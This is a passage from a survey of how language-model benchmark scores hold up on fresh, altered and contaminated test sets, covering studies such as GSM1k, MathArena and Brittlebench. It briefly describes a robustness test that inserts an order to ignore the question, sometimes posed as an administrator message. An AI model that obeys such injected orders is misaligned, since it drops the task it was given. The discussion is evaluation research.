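Phang's results support Bowman and Dahl on ranking models. Kiela and colleagues, who defend these datasets, recommend testing on every round and on good fixed test sets, not just on the newest and hardest items. Following this advice reduces the problem somewhat. Phang and colleagues add that researchers should test many models and not judge a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model that helped to build it.

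A larger test can separate strong models without such selection. With about 3,300 independently sampled items per model, the gap between scores of 95% and 96% equals its 95% margin of error, and a larger sample makes the difference clearer. But if 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%, and one that scores 96% must have matched some of the wrong labels.

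## Fresh test sets written to the old instructions

Researchers can build a fresh test set simply by following an old benchmark's instructions to collect new items, and keeping them whether or not models answer them correctly. A model's accuracy on the new set estimates how it would do on more items of the same kind, whereas questions kept because a model fails them are a poor guide to how it handles ordinary ones. The new set also helps expose contamination.

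### What can lower a score on new items

Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt ImageNet's test set, split the drop in a model's score into three parts. Let $A_D$ be a model's accuracy on all the photographs that the original procedure could have produced, and $A_{D'}$ its accuracy on all those that the repeat procedure could have produced. Then

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{old}} - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{\text{new}})$$

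The difference $A_{\text{old}} - A_D$ is the adaptivity gap. For years, researchers had tested designs on the same public test set and kept the ones that scored well, which can tune a model to the test set even if the model never trains on it. The difference $A_D - A_{D'}$ is the distribution gap, the effect of any accidental change in how the photographs were collected. The rest is sampling error, at most about one point either way with 10,000 new photographs.

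Recht and colleagues tested models from a decade of research, because one model's score can't show whether tuning or an accidental change in the photographs lowered its accuracy. Each point gained on the old set corresponded to a gain of roughly 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed. If tuning were to blame, the later models' gains should have been smaller on the new photographs. The researchers concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they used only the easiest photographs they had collected, the models scored almost as well as on the original set, which fits the selection bias that a later reanalysis found.

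### Collecting SQuAD four more times

Miller and colleagues built a fourth test set from new Wikipedia passages, in addition to the news, Reddit and Amazon sets discussed earlier. It shows how much scores drop when SQuAD's procedure is repeated on the same source of text. The researchers drew 48 unused articles from the same list as SQuAD's makers, in versions from around June 2016.

| Source of passages | Average drop, all models | Drop, BERT-Large | Drop, people | Points gained per extra point on SQuAD |
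|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

On new Wikipedia passages, people's F1 scores fell by more than the average model's, so the excess drop was slightly negative. Miller and colleagues saw no evidence that almost four years of competition had tuned the models to SQuAD's test set. A little doubt remains, because the 0.92 in the last column means that better models lost slightly more, as they would after mild tuning. But the best model fell by 2.7 points, the same as people, whose drop can't be due to tuning, so slightly noisier questions are a likelier cause.

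The much larger drops on Reddit and Amazon must therefore come mainly from the text itself, though it is less clear what makes this text hard. The mix of answer types explains little of the Reddit drop. Using each model's accuracy on different types of answer, such as names and numbers, the researchers calculated that the new mix should lower scores by 2 to 3 points, but they fell by 14. Differences in sentence structure and in the reasoning required also explained little. Badly written questions were not the cause either, since removing them by hand left the Amazon scores almost unchanged.

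### Distance from the line

In both studies, a model's old score predicted its new one very well. A straight line accounted for 99% of the variation in scores on new Wikipedia passages and 89% on Amazon reviews. For ImageNet, the line was

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Effective robustness, a measure proposed by Taori and colleagues, is a model's distance above or below such a line. The ImageNet line predicts that a model scoring 80% on the old photographs will score 68.6% on the new ones. A hypothetical model that scored 73% on the new ones would have lost 7 points, but its effective robustness would be +4.4. The most accurate real model on the old set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The line predicts 71.8% for that model, so its effective robustness was about zero, and its loss of almost 11 points was normal for a model that accurate.

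A few reading models were further from the trend. Delphi, which had trained on six question-answering datasets, scored 94.7 on SQuAD and 88.0 on Reddit. SpanBERT scored nearly the same on SQuAD, 94.6, but only 85.4 on Reddit. Several other models with the same extra training data as Delphi showed little or no benefit, so variety in the data doesn't reliably help. One version of XLNet fell well below the trend, dropping from 95.1 on SQuAD to 79.0 on Reddit, while people dropped from 95.1 to 92.2.

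A straight line fits badly over a wide range of scores. Recht and colleagues tested an older kind of image classifier, from before modern neural networks, which scored 35.1% on the old photographs and 24.1% on the new. The line predicts 18.8%, so this weak classifier appears to have an effective robustness of more than 5 percentage points, probably because the line fits poorly at low accuracies. Miller and colleagues got a better fit by rescaling the scores to stretch out the differences near 0% and 100%.

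*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that people have taken the regular pattern in image recognition as evidence that decades of reuse did not spoil the field's benchmarks. It also cites evidence that scores on grade-school mathematics predict performance on fresh problems less accurately.

### New school mathematics problems

Much of that evidence comes from GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned it for about $180,000 and describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a set number of steps, without using a chatbot. Another person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of the 2,108 problems written, 1,419 passed. After a further audit,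 the researchers removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, since larger numbers can make a problem harder for a model.

Two tests with people checked how closely the new GSM1k problems matched the old GSM8K ones. In the first, 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem in groups that also had four old ones. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In the second, 14 people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. They solved an average of 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may have been slightly easier. The group was small, and the count depends on speed as well as accuracy, but the result gives no reason to expect models to do worse on GSM1k.

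A third check used models whose training data predated GSM8K. These models also scored about the same on both sets, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because some of them scored too low for a drop to show. The largest version of GPT-2, for example, got less than 1% right on either set.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
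| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The drop for any one model is uncertain, since sampling error alone gives a margin of about ±3.4 points for a model that gets around three-quarters of the problems right. The drop also changes with the prompt. When the prompt used different solved examples, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank to 2.3 points, while the drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. The pattern across families is more convincing, because almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems, whatever its size.

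Mistral Large was the exception in its family. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has seen the test. The weaker models had also learned a good deal. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved just over half of the new problems, which it could not have done by recalling old answers.

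### Signs of memorisation

To test whether memory explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable each model found the text of GSM8K's test problems. They used the average log-probability per character,

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $c$ is the number of characters in a problem, and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Text that a model has trained on should be more predictable to it.

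Models tended to have larger drops when the test problems were more predictable to them. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by predictability and by size of drop gave the same order. (Its abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6.) Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, though the problems were not especially predictable to it. The Llemma models hardly dropped, even though the problems were very predictable to them and their published training data contained a few of them.

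So contamination doesn't always inflate a score, and other things can inflate one too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on material resembling GSM8K, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it. Picking versions this way would create the adaptivity gap that Recht and colleagues looked for in image models but did not find.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) deliberately added the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, to the training data of small models. Even a single copy lowered a model's error below the estimated minimum it could reach with unlimited training on clean data. More training on fresh text reduced the effect. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect in a frontier model could be very different.

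Overlap between training data and tests has been common for years. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites audits in which developers flagged examples for overlap: over 90% of those in some benchmarks for GPT-3, and more than 16% of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, for Llama 2. These models are old, and as the Llemma result shows, overlap alone doesn't prove that a score is inflated.

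*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a more recent example. Researchers wrote the start of the reasoning for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and had the model list the instructions for a task on musical harmony. It listed the ranges of all four voices, which the task's hidden test checked but its instructions never mentioned. The paper interprets this as the model recalling the hidden test, but harmony textbooks give fairly standard ranges, so the model could have inferred at least some of them.

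*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes search-time contamination, in which an agent that can search the web finds the answer online during the test. This can inflate scores even on a benchmark that was absent from the model's training data. A fresh test set therefore stops being safe once its answers are online, unless the testers restrict search.

### This year's competition papers

By 2025, the best models had little room left to improve on GSM8K. Mathematics competitions have harder problems, and their organisers write new ones every year for human contestants. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME and HMMT, two competitions for strong high-school students.

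One year's exam may be harder than the next year's, so the researchers used contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Suppose contestants at a certain rank scored 70% in 2024 and 60% in 2025. A model that scored 60% on the 2025 exam should have scored about 70% on the 2024 one. On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this method predicts, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. On HMMT, which is less prominent, the gaps were much smaller.

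Balunovic and colleagues attribute the AIME result to contamination, and for QwQ-Preview-32B it is hard to think of another explanation. The cause of the smaller discrepancies is less certain. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so a difference of 10 points is only three problems. Many models deviated in the same direction, but this doesn't prove contamination, because they all answered the same problems. If the 2024 exam happened to suit language models better than people, all of them would have benefited.

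A new exam can also contain old ideas. The researchers found problems online similar to one HMMT problem and to 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, though mostly the easier ones.

The best models still did very well on the newer exams. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 and 88.3% on HMMT 2025, while the top 1% of human participants scored 84.4% and 66.8%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a May update, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. The same model scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. The best model available before the 2025 olympiad scored just under 5% on that year's problems.

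GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, after all three competitions, so contamination could have affected these scores. The Putnam competition for US undergraduates provided a cleaner test in December 2025. The researchers ran models available at the time and submitted the solutions to the official jury, which knew the solutions came from AI. A DeepSeek system scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human participants. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

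### Why the drops are smaller, and what they miss

Miller and colleagues also tested their SQuAD models on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, so fresh and hostile tests can be compared on the same models. The table gives F1 scores for BERT-Large, a variant of XLNet, and BiDAF, an older reading model.

| Test | BERT-Large | XLNet-123 | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 92.7 | 94.9 | 77.2 |
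| New Wikipedia passages | 90.8 | 92.2 | 76.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 80.8 | 85.7 | 56.2 |
| Random distractor | 71.1 | 78.4 | 46.2 |
| Worst distractor | 61.3 | 68.9 | 35.8 |

We would expect this order from the share of items on which a shortcut fails. In a fresh set from the same source, that share should be about the same as before, so the score barely changes. A new source can change the share, though nobody chose the Amazon reviews to maximize it. Hostile tests and adversarial filtering are designed to raise it.

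BERT-Large lost 31 points on the worst distractors, but only about 2 on new questions about Wikipedia. The larger drop matters if people are likely to try to mislead the system. For ordinary use, the claim that a model's ability "collapses" outside its benchmark should rest on a large drop on items that nobody selected for difficulty, preferably from the source where people will use the model. The drops on Amazon reviews come closest, but BERT-Large's F1 score stayed above 80 even there.

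The same comparison shows the main weakness of fresh test sets. BERT-Large was already susceptible to distractors, but its results on the new Wikipedia questions barely showed it. People who follow the old instructions tend to reproduce the old cues, so the word-only model in the film-review example would score 90% again on a fresh batch.

The more closely a new test matches the old one, the more likely it is to preserve shortcuts that models can use. GSM1k's writers worked from GSM8K examples, and people could barely tell the two sets apart. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets is therefore a good test for memorised problems, but any habit of GSM8K's writers that helps a model is probably in GSM1k as well. GPT-4o's nearly identical scores are good evidence that it wasn't reciting answers, but much weaker evidence that it wasn't using a shortcut. To look for a shortcut, researchers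 have to deliberately change the patterns those habits produce, for instance by altering the GSM8K problems.

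## Familiar questions with changed numbers, wording or rules

Researchers can disrupt the patterns in a benchmark by changing one thing about an old question. A solver with the required skill should do about as well as before, but one who knows only the usual form of the question should do worse. The most drastic version is a counterfactual task, which changes a rule of a familiar task, for example by asking for arithmetic in base 9.

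### Addition in base 9

Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and you carry at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, you start on the right. Seven plus five is twelve, which is one nine with three left over, so you write 3 and carry 1. On the left, two plus three plus the carried one is six. The answer is 63, compared with 62 in base 10. Apart from carrying at nine, this is the procedure children learn at school.

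In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each of five number bases. They asked the plain question, then asked it again with the words "Let's think step by step", and later also put 16 worked examples before the question.

| Base | Plain question | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
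| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 mostly understood the notation. When asked for the next number after a given one (after 28 in base 9 comes 30), it was right 90% of the time. Familiarity seems to matter more than difficulty. GPT-4 did better on plain questions in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. A person would hardly find base 16 easier, since it needs six extra digits.

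The worked examples make the low scores look less damning. After seeing 16 of them, GPT-4 solved 88% of the base-9 sums, so it could usually carry out the procedure once it had been shown how. But the gains were levelling off by then, and Wu and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the gap.

They tried 11 tasks in all. These are some of GPT-4's other scores, all with the step-by-step prompt:

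| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the output of a Python program | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Find the main subject and verb | English words come in another order | 76% | 66–70% |
| Turn compass directions into coordinates | The compass is upside down | 98% | 9% |

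PaLM-2, a Google model, scored 84% with the ordinary compass and 91% with the upside-down one. The same change sharply lowered another model's score, perhaps because the two had trained on different data. In most tasks, though, the models that did best under the usual rule also did best under the changed one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models were partly reasoning and partly reciting.

They did not test people, so we can't calculate an excess drop. They suspect people would also do worse under time pressure but could manage with enough time. Some of the changed tasks are also slightly harder in themselves, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average.

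All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. GPT-5.5 probably doesn't have the same trouble with two-digit sums in base 9, given its results on this year's olympiad problems, but this is an inference from a different test.

### People and models on the same altered alphabets

A dispute over letter puzzles produced better evidence about people. In one puzzle, *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, and the solver has to say what *i j k l* should become. Most people answer *i j k m*. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was repeating patterns from its training data, so they wrote new puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, and GPT-3 did worse on them.

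Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and models analogy problems in altered alphabets. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols. In one alphabet, *b* and *u* swap places, so *b* comes after *t*. If *a u c d* becomes *a u c e*, then *q r s t* should become *q r s b*.

On the simplest puzzles, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger, and did worst with symbols. The contrast was less clear on harder puzzles. When the solver had to take an extra step, such as applying the change to a reversed string, people averaged 35.8% and GPT-4 27.1%. On these puzzles, people's scores also dropped substantially when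 symbols replaced the letters.

Lewis and Mitchell found a larger effect with grids of numbers. A simple grid might have the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5, and 6 6 followed by a blank. In some grids, they replaced the digits with symbols. In others, they kept the digits but moved the blank from its usual place at the bottom right.

| Grid | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
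| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Blank moved | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |

GPT-4 scored higher than people at first, but its score fell by 33.3 points when the blank moved, while the human score rose by 5.6. Its excess drop was therefore 38.9 points. Different people solved each kind of grid, so part of the human rise may be chance. GPT-4 located the blank correctly in all nine checks. It may do better with a blank at the end because it learned to continue text. When the blank is in the middle, it has to use numbers that come after the blank, and the prompt told it to give only the answer.

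### Was it only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered alphabets also test counting. A model must work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar alphabet, they argued, and language models were known to be bad at counting. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. It used these programs to look up the letters' positions, without being told to, and did about as well as people. It did equally well on an alphabet the researchers had just invented, so it was not recalling published answers.

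GPT-4 still got 50 of 120 puzzles wrong. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of those errors (46%) followed a different but reasonable rule, so the scoring marked some sensible answers wrong. In one puzzle, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters also works and gives a different answer on the next string. People's errors were of this kind about as often (39%).

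The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to count. The researchers told the ordinary version to give only its answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning, which may have helped by itself. Finding the letter after *t* also doesn't strictly require counting, since the solver can read the next item in the list. In Lewis and Mitchell's checks, the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one, which also makes it unlikely that they had misunderstood the instructions. Difficulty with counting could explain many of the errors when the rule was to skip a letter, but it doesn't explain the errors on grids with a moved blank.

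Newer models are much better at counting letters. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning first and 99.3% of the time with a lot of reasoning. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way. The test had only five items, repeated many times. Some models had also improved at unfamiliar analogies by 2024. In *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3 did as well as people at matching meaningless strings to the relations between words, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did worse.

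### Word problems as templates

Changing a problem's numbers is a smaller departure than changing its rules. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K's test set into templates. The apple problem from the beginning would become "{name} has {x} apples and gives {y} to {friend}. How many does {name} have left?", where x is larger than y and the answer is x − y. A program can then fill in names and numbers as many times as needed and calculate the right answer each time. Kodavali and Singh (2026) note in *LANTERN* that the models did worse when the numbers changed.

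Many of the smaller drops could be chance. Suppose a model solves 90% of the problems that the templates can produce. Its score on any one set of 100 will vary with a standard deviation of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

or 3 points. An original score of 93% and an average of 90% on the new versions would therefore be unremarkable. Generating 50 new versions of every problem would make the new average more precise, but the original score would still rest on 100 answers. It doesn't help much to find the same small drop in 20 models either, because they all answered the same 100 original problems, which may happen to be slightly easier than what the templates produce. If the program draws larger numbers than the original writers used, the arithmetic gets harder too.

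Chance can't explain the drop in accuracy on a companion test, GSM-NoOp. The researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as a remark that three of the apples are rather small. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that a single clause cut the worst-affected model's accuracy by 65%.

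Golsefid used the same 100 original problems to test four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are newer than GSM-Symbolic. A language model rewrote the problems in several ways and to several degrees, and automatic checks discarded about a fifth of the rewrites, for example because the meaning had changed. The scores below give more weight to tests where more of the text changed.

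| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Different layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Extra background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Misspelled or damaged words | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
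| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Adding irrelevant sentences hardly changed the accuracy of o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o mini lost 21 points. The result is encouraging for the two stronger models, but the automatic checks may have removed the most confusing additions and made the test easier than GSM-NoOp. Differences of a point or two mean little with only 100 underlying problems.

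The last row is harder to interpret. In those tests, the text after the problem contained a wrong hint or an order to ignore the question, sometimes presented as a message from an administrator. A model that follows such an order may still be able to do the arithmetic.

Golsefid also made some problems impossible to answer, so that the right response was to say so. Three of the models did this for only 7% to 8% of these problems, and the smallest model, Phi-4-mini, did it for 47%. Missing an impossible premise is a weakness, but noticing one is a different skill from solving the original problem. These problems are the main reason that o4-mini's overall accuracy fell from 98% to 65% at the highest difficulty, so that drop shouldn't count as evidence that it can't transfer its arithmetic.

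### When the old method stops working

A template changes a problem's details but keeps the method for solving it. *MATH-Perturb*, by Huang and colleagues (2025), gives each of its competition problems a simple variation, which the original method still solves, and a hard variation, which makes that method fail.

Suppose you want to count the ways to choose 2 people from a row of 10. The standard formula gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. A simple variation changes the row to 12 people, and the same formula gives 66. A hard variation keeps the row of 10 but requires that the 2 people not be sitting next to each other. The wording is almost the same, but the formula now wrongly includes the nine neighbouring pairs, so the right answer is 45 − 9 = 36.

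The hard variation is a better test of whether a model answers the question as written. A model that has memorised the problem, or a method for similar-looking problems, may still answer 45. But the extra step also makes the hard variation harder for people, so a lower score alone doesn't show that a model relied on memorisation. The wrong answers are more informative than the score. If a model answers 45 far more often than 35 or 37, it is probably applying the old method, just as wrong answers copied from a distractor sentence suggested word matching in Jia and Liang's experiment.

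### What happens inside a model when its answer flips

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) looked for where inside a model a harmless change to a problem starts to cause errors. They made 677 pairs, each with a GSM8K problem and an altered version. About half of the altered versions had new names, and the rest had numbers in another format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted a flip whenever a model solved the original problem but not the altered one.

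| Model | Flips, all pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These figures count only changes from right to wrong, so they don't measure the drop in accuracy. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each version, it would go from right to wrong on 16% of pairs (0.8 × 0.2) and from wrong to right on another 16%, leaving its accuracy unchanged. Even so, the rates for number formats are surprisingly high for such a slight edit, and much higher than the small losses from paraphrasing in Golsefid's study. They are worth checking with a different prompt.

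A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each updating an internal state. Han and colleagues used several methods to compare the two versions of a problem as they passed through these layers.

A method called the logit lens converts the internal state after each layer into a prediction of the next token, as if the model had stopped there. The researchers recorded the first layer at which the two versions led to different predictions. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the predictions first differed at layer 9.1 on average for flipped pairs and 11.6 for the others. In the other models, they also differed about two layers earlier for flipped pairs.

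They also measured whether the difference between the versions kept growing. Their index is the share of later layers at which the difference increased, so a rise at 6 of 10 layers would give 0.6. In Mistral-7B, flipped pairs averaged 0.62 and unflipped pairs averaged 0.55. The index predicts flips only weakly. A random flipped pair would have a higher index than a random unflipped pair about 68% of the time in Mistral-7B and less often in the other models, compared with 50% by chance.

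To test for causes, the researchers copied parts of the internal state from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. This is called activation patching. If the right answer comes back, the trouble must have been in the part that they replaced. They tried it on 60 flips per model:

| Model | Right answer restored by patching | Failures repaired by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
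| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |

In the last column, the researchers added a fixed correction to the internal state, based on the average difference between original and altered problems. They had also switched off components one at a time to see whether this restored the right answer. In Mistral-7B, this worked more often with the attention components, which move information between words, and in Qwen2.5-7B with the components that process each position separately.

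Han and colleagues conclude that there are three types of failure, which they call localized, distributed and entangled. But each type comes from a single model, so the differences may just be peculiarities of these three models. The patching result for Llama-3-8B shows that failures can often be corrected at some point inside the model. Yet a general repair fixed only about one failure in eight, even in that model. The experiment helps locate where the processing of the two versions diverges more than it explains why "5 dollars" should be harder than "$5". The researchers studied no models larger than 8 billion parameters, so we don't know whether frontier models fail in similar ways.

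### Text that people might also misread

New names and paraphrases leave a text easy to read, but typing errors make it harder, and with enough of them people also begin to make mistakes. A study that averages results across both kinds of change can make harmless rewording look more damaging than it is.

Kodavali and Singh tested 12 open models of at most 14 billion parameters on questions with typing errors, doubled letters or missing letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. One altered question begins "Which ov thr following fallacies happens which slmeone concludes". Most readers could work this out, but a hurried reader might have to start again because the error turned "when" into another real word, "which".

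On MMLU, typing errors lowered Phi-3.5-mini's score by as much as 10.6%, the largest drop of any model. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. A small Gemma model sometimes scored slightly higher on questions with typing errors than on the originals. There was no clear pattern on a set of very hard science questions, where typing errors can't have much effect on questions a model would get wrong anyway.

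The researchers compared the original and damaged questions by word frequency and by a numerical measure of meaning, and found them similar. Neither comparison shows that people would still answer correctly. Without human scores, a 10.6% drop with half the words misspelled could mean that the model is fragile or that the test had become harder for everyone.

### Taking away the right answer

*LANTERN* also includes changes to the answer options. In one, Kodavali and Singh replaced the right option with "None of these", which then became the right answer. This lowered accuracy more than any of their other changes on all but one benchmark. Replacing a wrong option with the same words slightly raised most scores, so the phrase itself did not cause the drop.

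Bedi and colleagues (2025) made a similar change to medical exam questions. They replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", and the models' accuracy fell. For example, if a question asks how to treat a patient, a doctor who knows the right treatment should notice that it is missing, but a model that has learned to pick whichever treatment best fits the description will choose a wrong one.

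The altered question is more demanding, though, because the solver has to be confident enough to reject every other option, while in the original an unsure solver can succeed by choosing the most plausible of four. Students also learn that "none of the above" is often a filler. A fair comparison needs doctors or students to take the altered exam, since their scores might fall too.

The exception in *LANTERN* was MUSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories, where accuracy rose when "None of these" replaced the right answer. Kodavali and Singh found that when a question had only two or three options, the models tended to choose "None of these" regardless of the other options. A test in which "None of these" is always correct can therefore also mislead, because a model with this tendency will score well on it. Mixing altered and unaltered questions would reveal the tendency.

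### What newer models still lose

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open models. They applied four groups of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the average number of points each model lost to the most harmful change in each group.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
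|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Stray quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Typing errors, missing words, and split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost almost no accuracy when the wording changed but the text stayed readable. It and GPT-5 both lost more when the words were damaged. GPT-5's loss of 5.7 points on paraphrased questions is the most worrying result for a frontier model here, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may even have made the questions easier to follow. But the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its usual performance is probably better.

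All of these numbers are somewhat pessimistic because they use the worst change in each group, much as Jia and Liang's harsher test used the worst distractor. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points across three harmful kinds of word damage. Writing out its reasoning raised its overall accuracy but reduced the loss only to 2.4 points. By contrast, o4-mini, a reasoning model, lost nothing to damaged words in Golsefid's study, which kept every number in the problems intact.

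Romanou and colleagues also ask how much of a model's inconsistency comes from the wording. They divide the variation in right and wrong answers into a part due to some questions being harder than others, $V_{\text{item}}$, and a part due to different versions of the same question, $V_{\text{prompt}}$:

$$\text{brittleness} = \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}}$$

Suppose a model always solves 80 of 100 questions, whatever the wording, and solves the other 20 in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 90%. $V_{\text{item}}$ is 0.04 and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.05, so its brittleness is 56%. A model that always solves 90 questions and never solves the other 10 has the same accuracy but zero brittleness. In the experiment, the wording accounted for roughly half of the variation in most open models and more than a quarter in the frontier models. These shares are upper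 limits because the researchers ran each version only once, so a model that would have answered differently on a second try with identical wording also counts as brittle. A model that makes very few mistakes can also have a high share if those mistakes depend on the wording.

Small changes matter most when two models have similar scores. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The number of solved examples in the prompt can also reverse a ranking. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) found that a small Qwen model scored 3.8 points below a small Llama model on easy science questions when the prompt had no examples, and 16.6 points above it when the prompt had two. Adding the two examples lowered the Llama model's score, but not when the researchers presented them as earlier turns in a conversation.

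The studies differ in whether they checked the altered questions on people:

| Study | Strongest or newest models | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Did not take the test |
| Lewis and Mitchell | GPT-4 | Solved the altered puzzles |
| Webb and colleagues | GPT-4 with code | Solved the altered puzzles |
| Golsefid | o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Did not take the test |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Did not take the test |
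| Kodavali and Singh | Phi-4 | Did not take the test |
| Romanou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | Checked a sample for changes in meaning |

In *Brittlebench*, three experts examined samples of the most heavily damaged questions, and a language model judged a larger sample of all the changes. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question still contained everything needed to answer it. This rules out most broken questions, but people can still make more mistakes on the changed questions, especially if they have to decipher them first.

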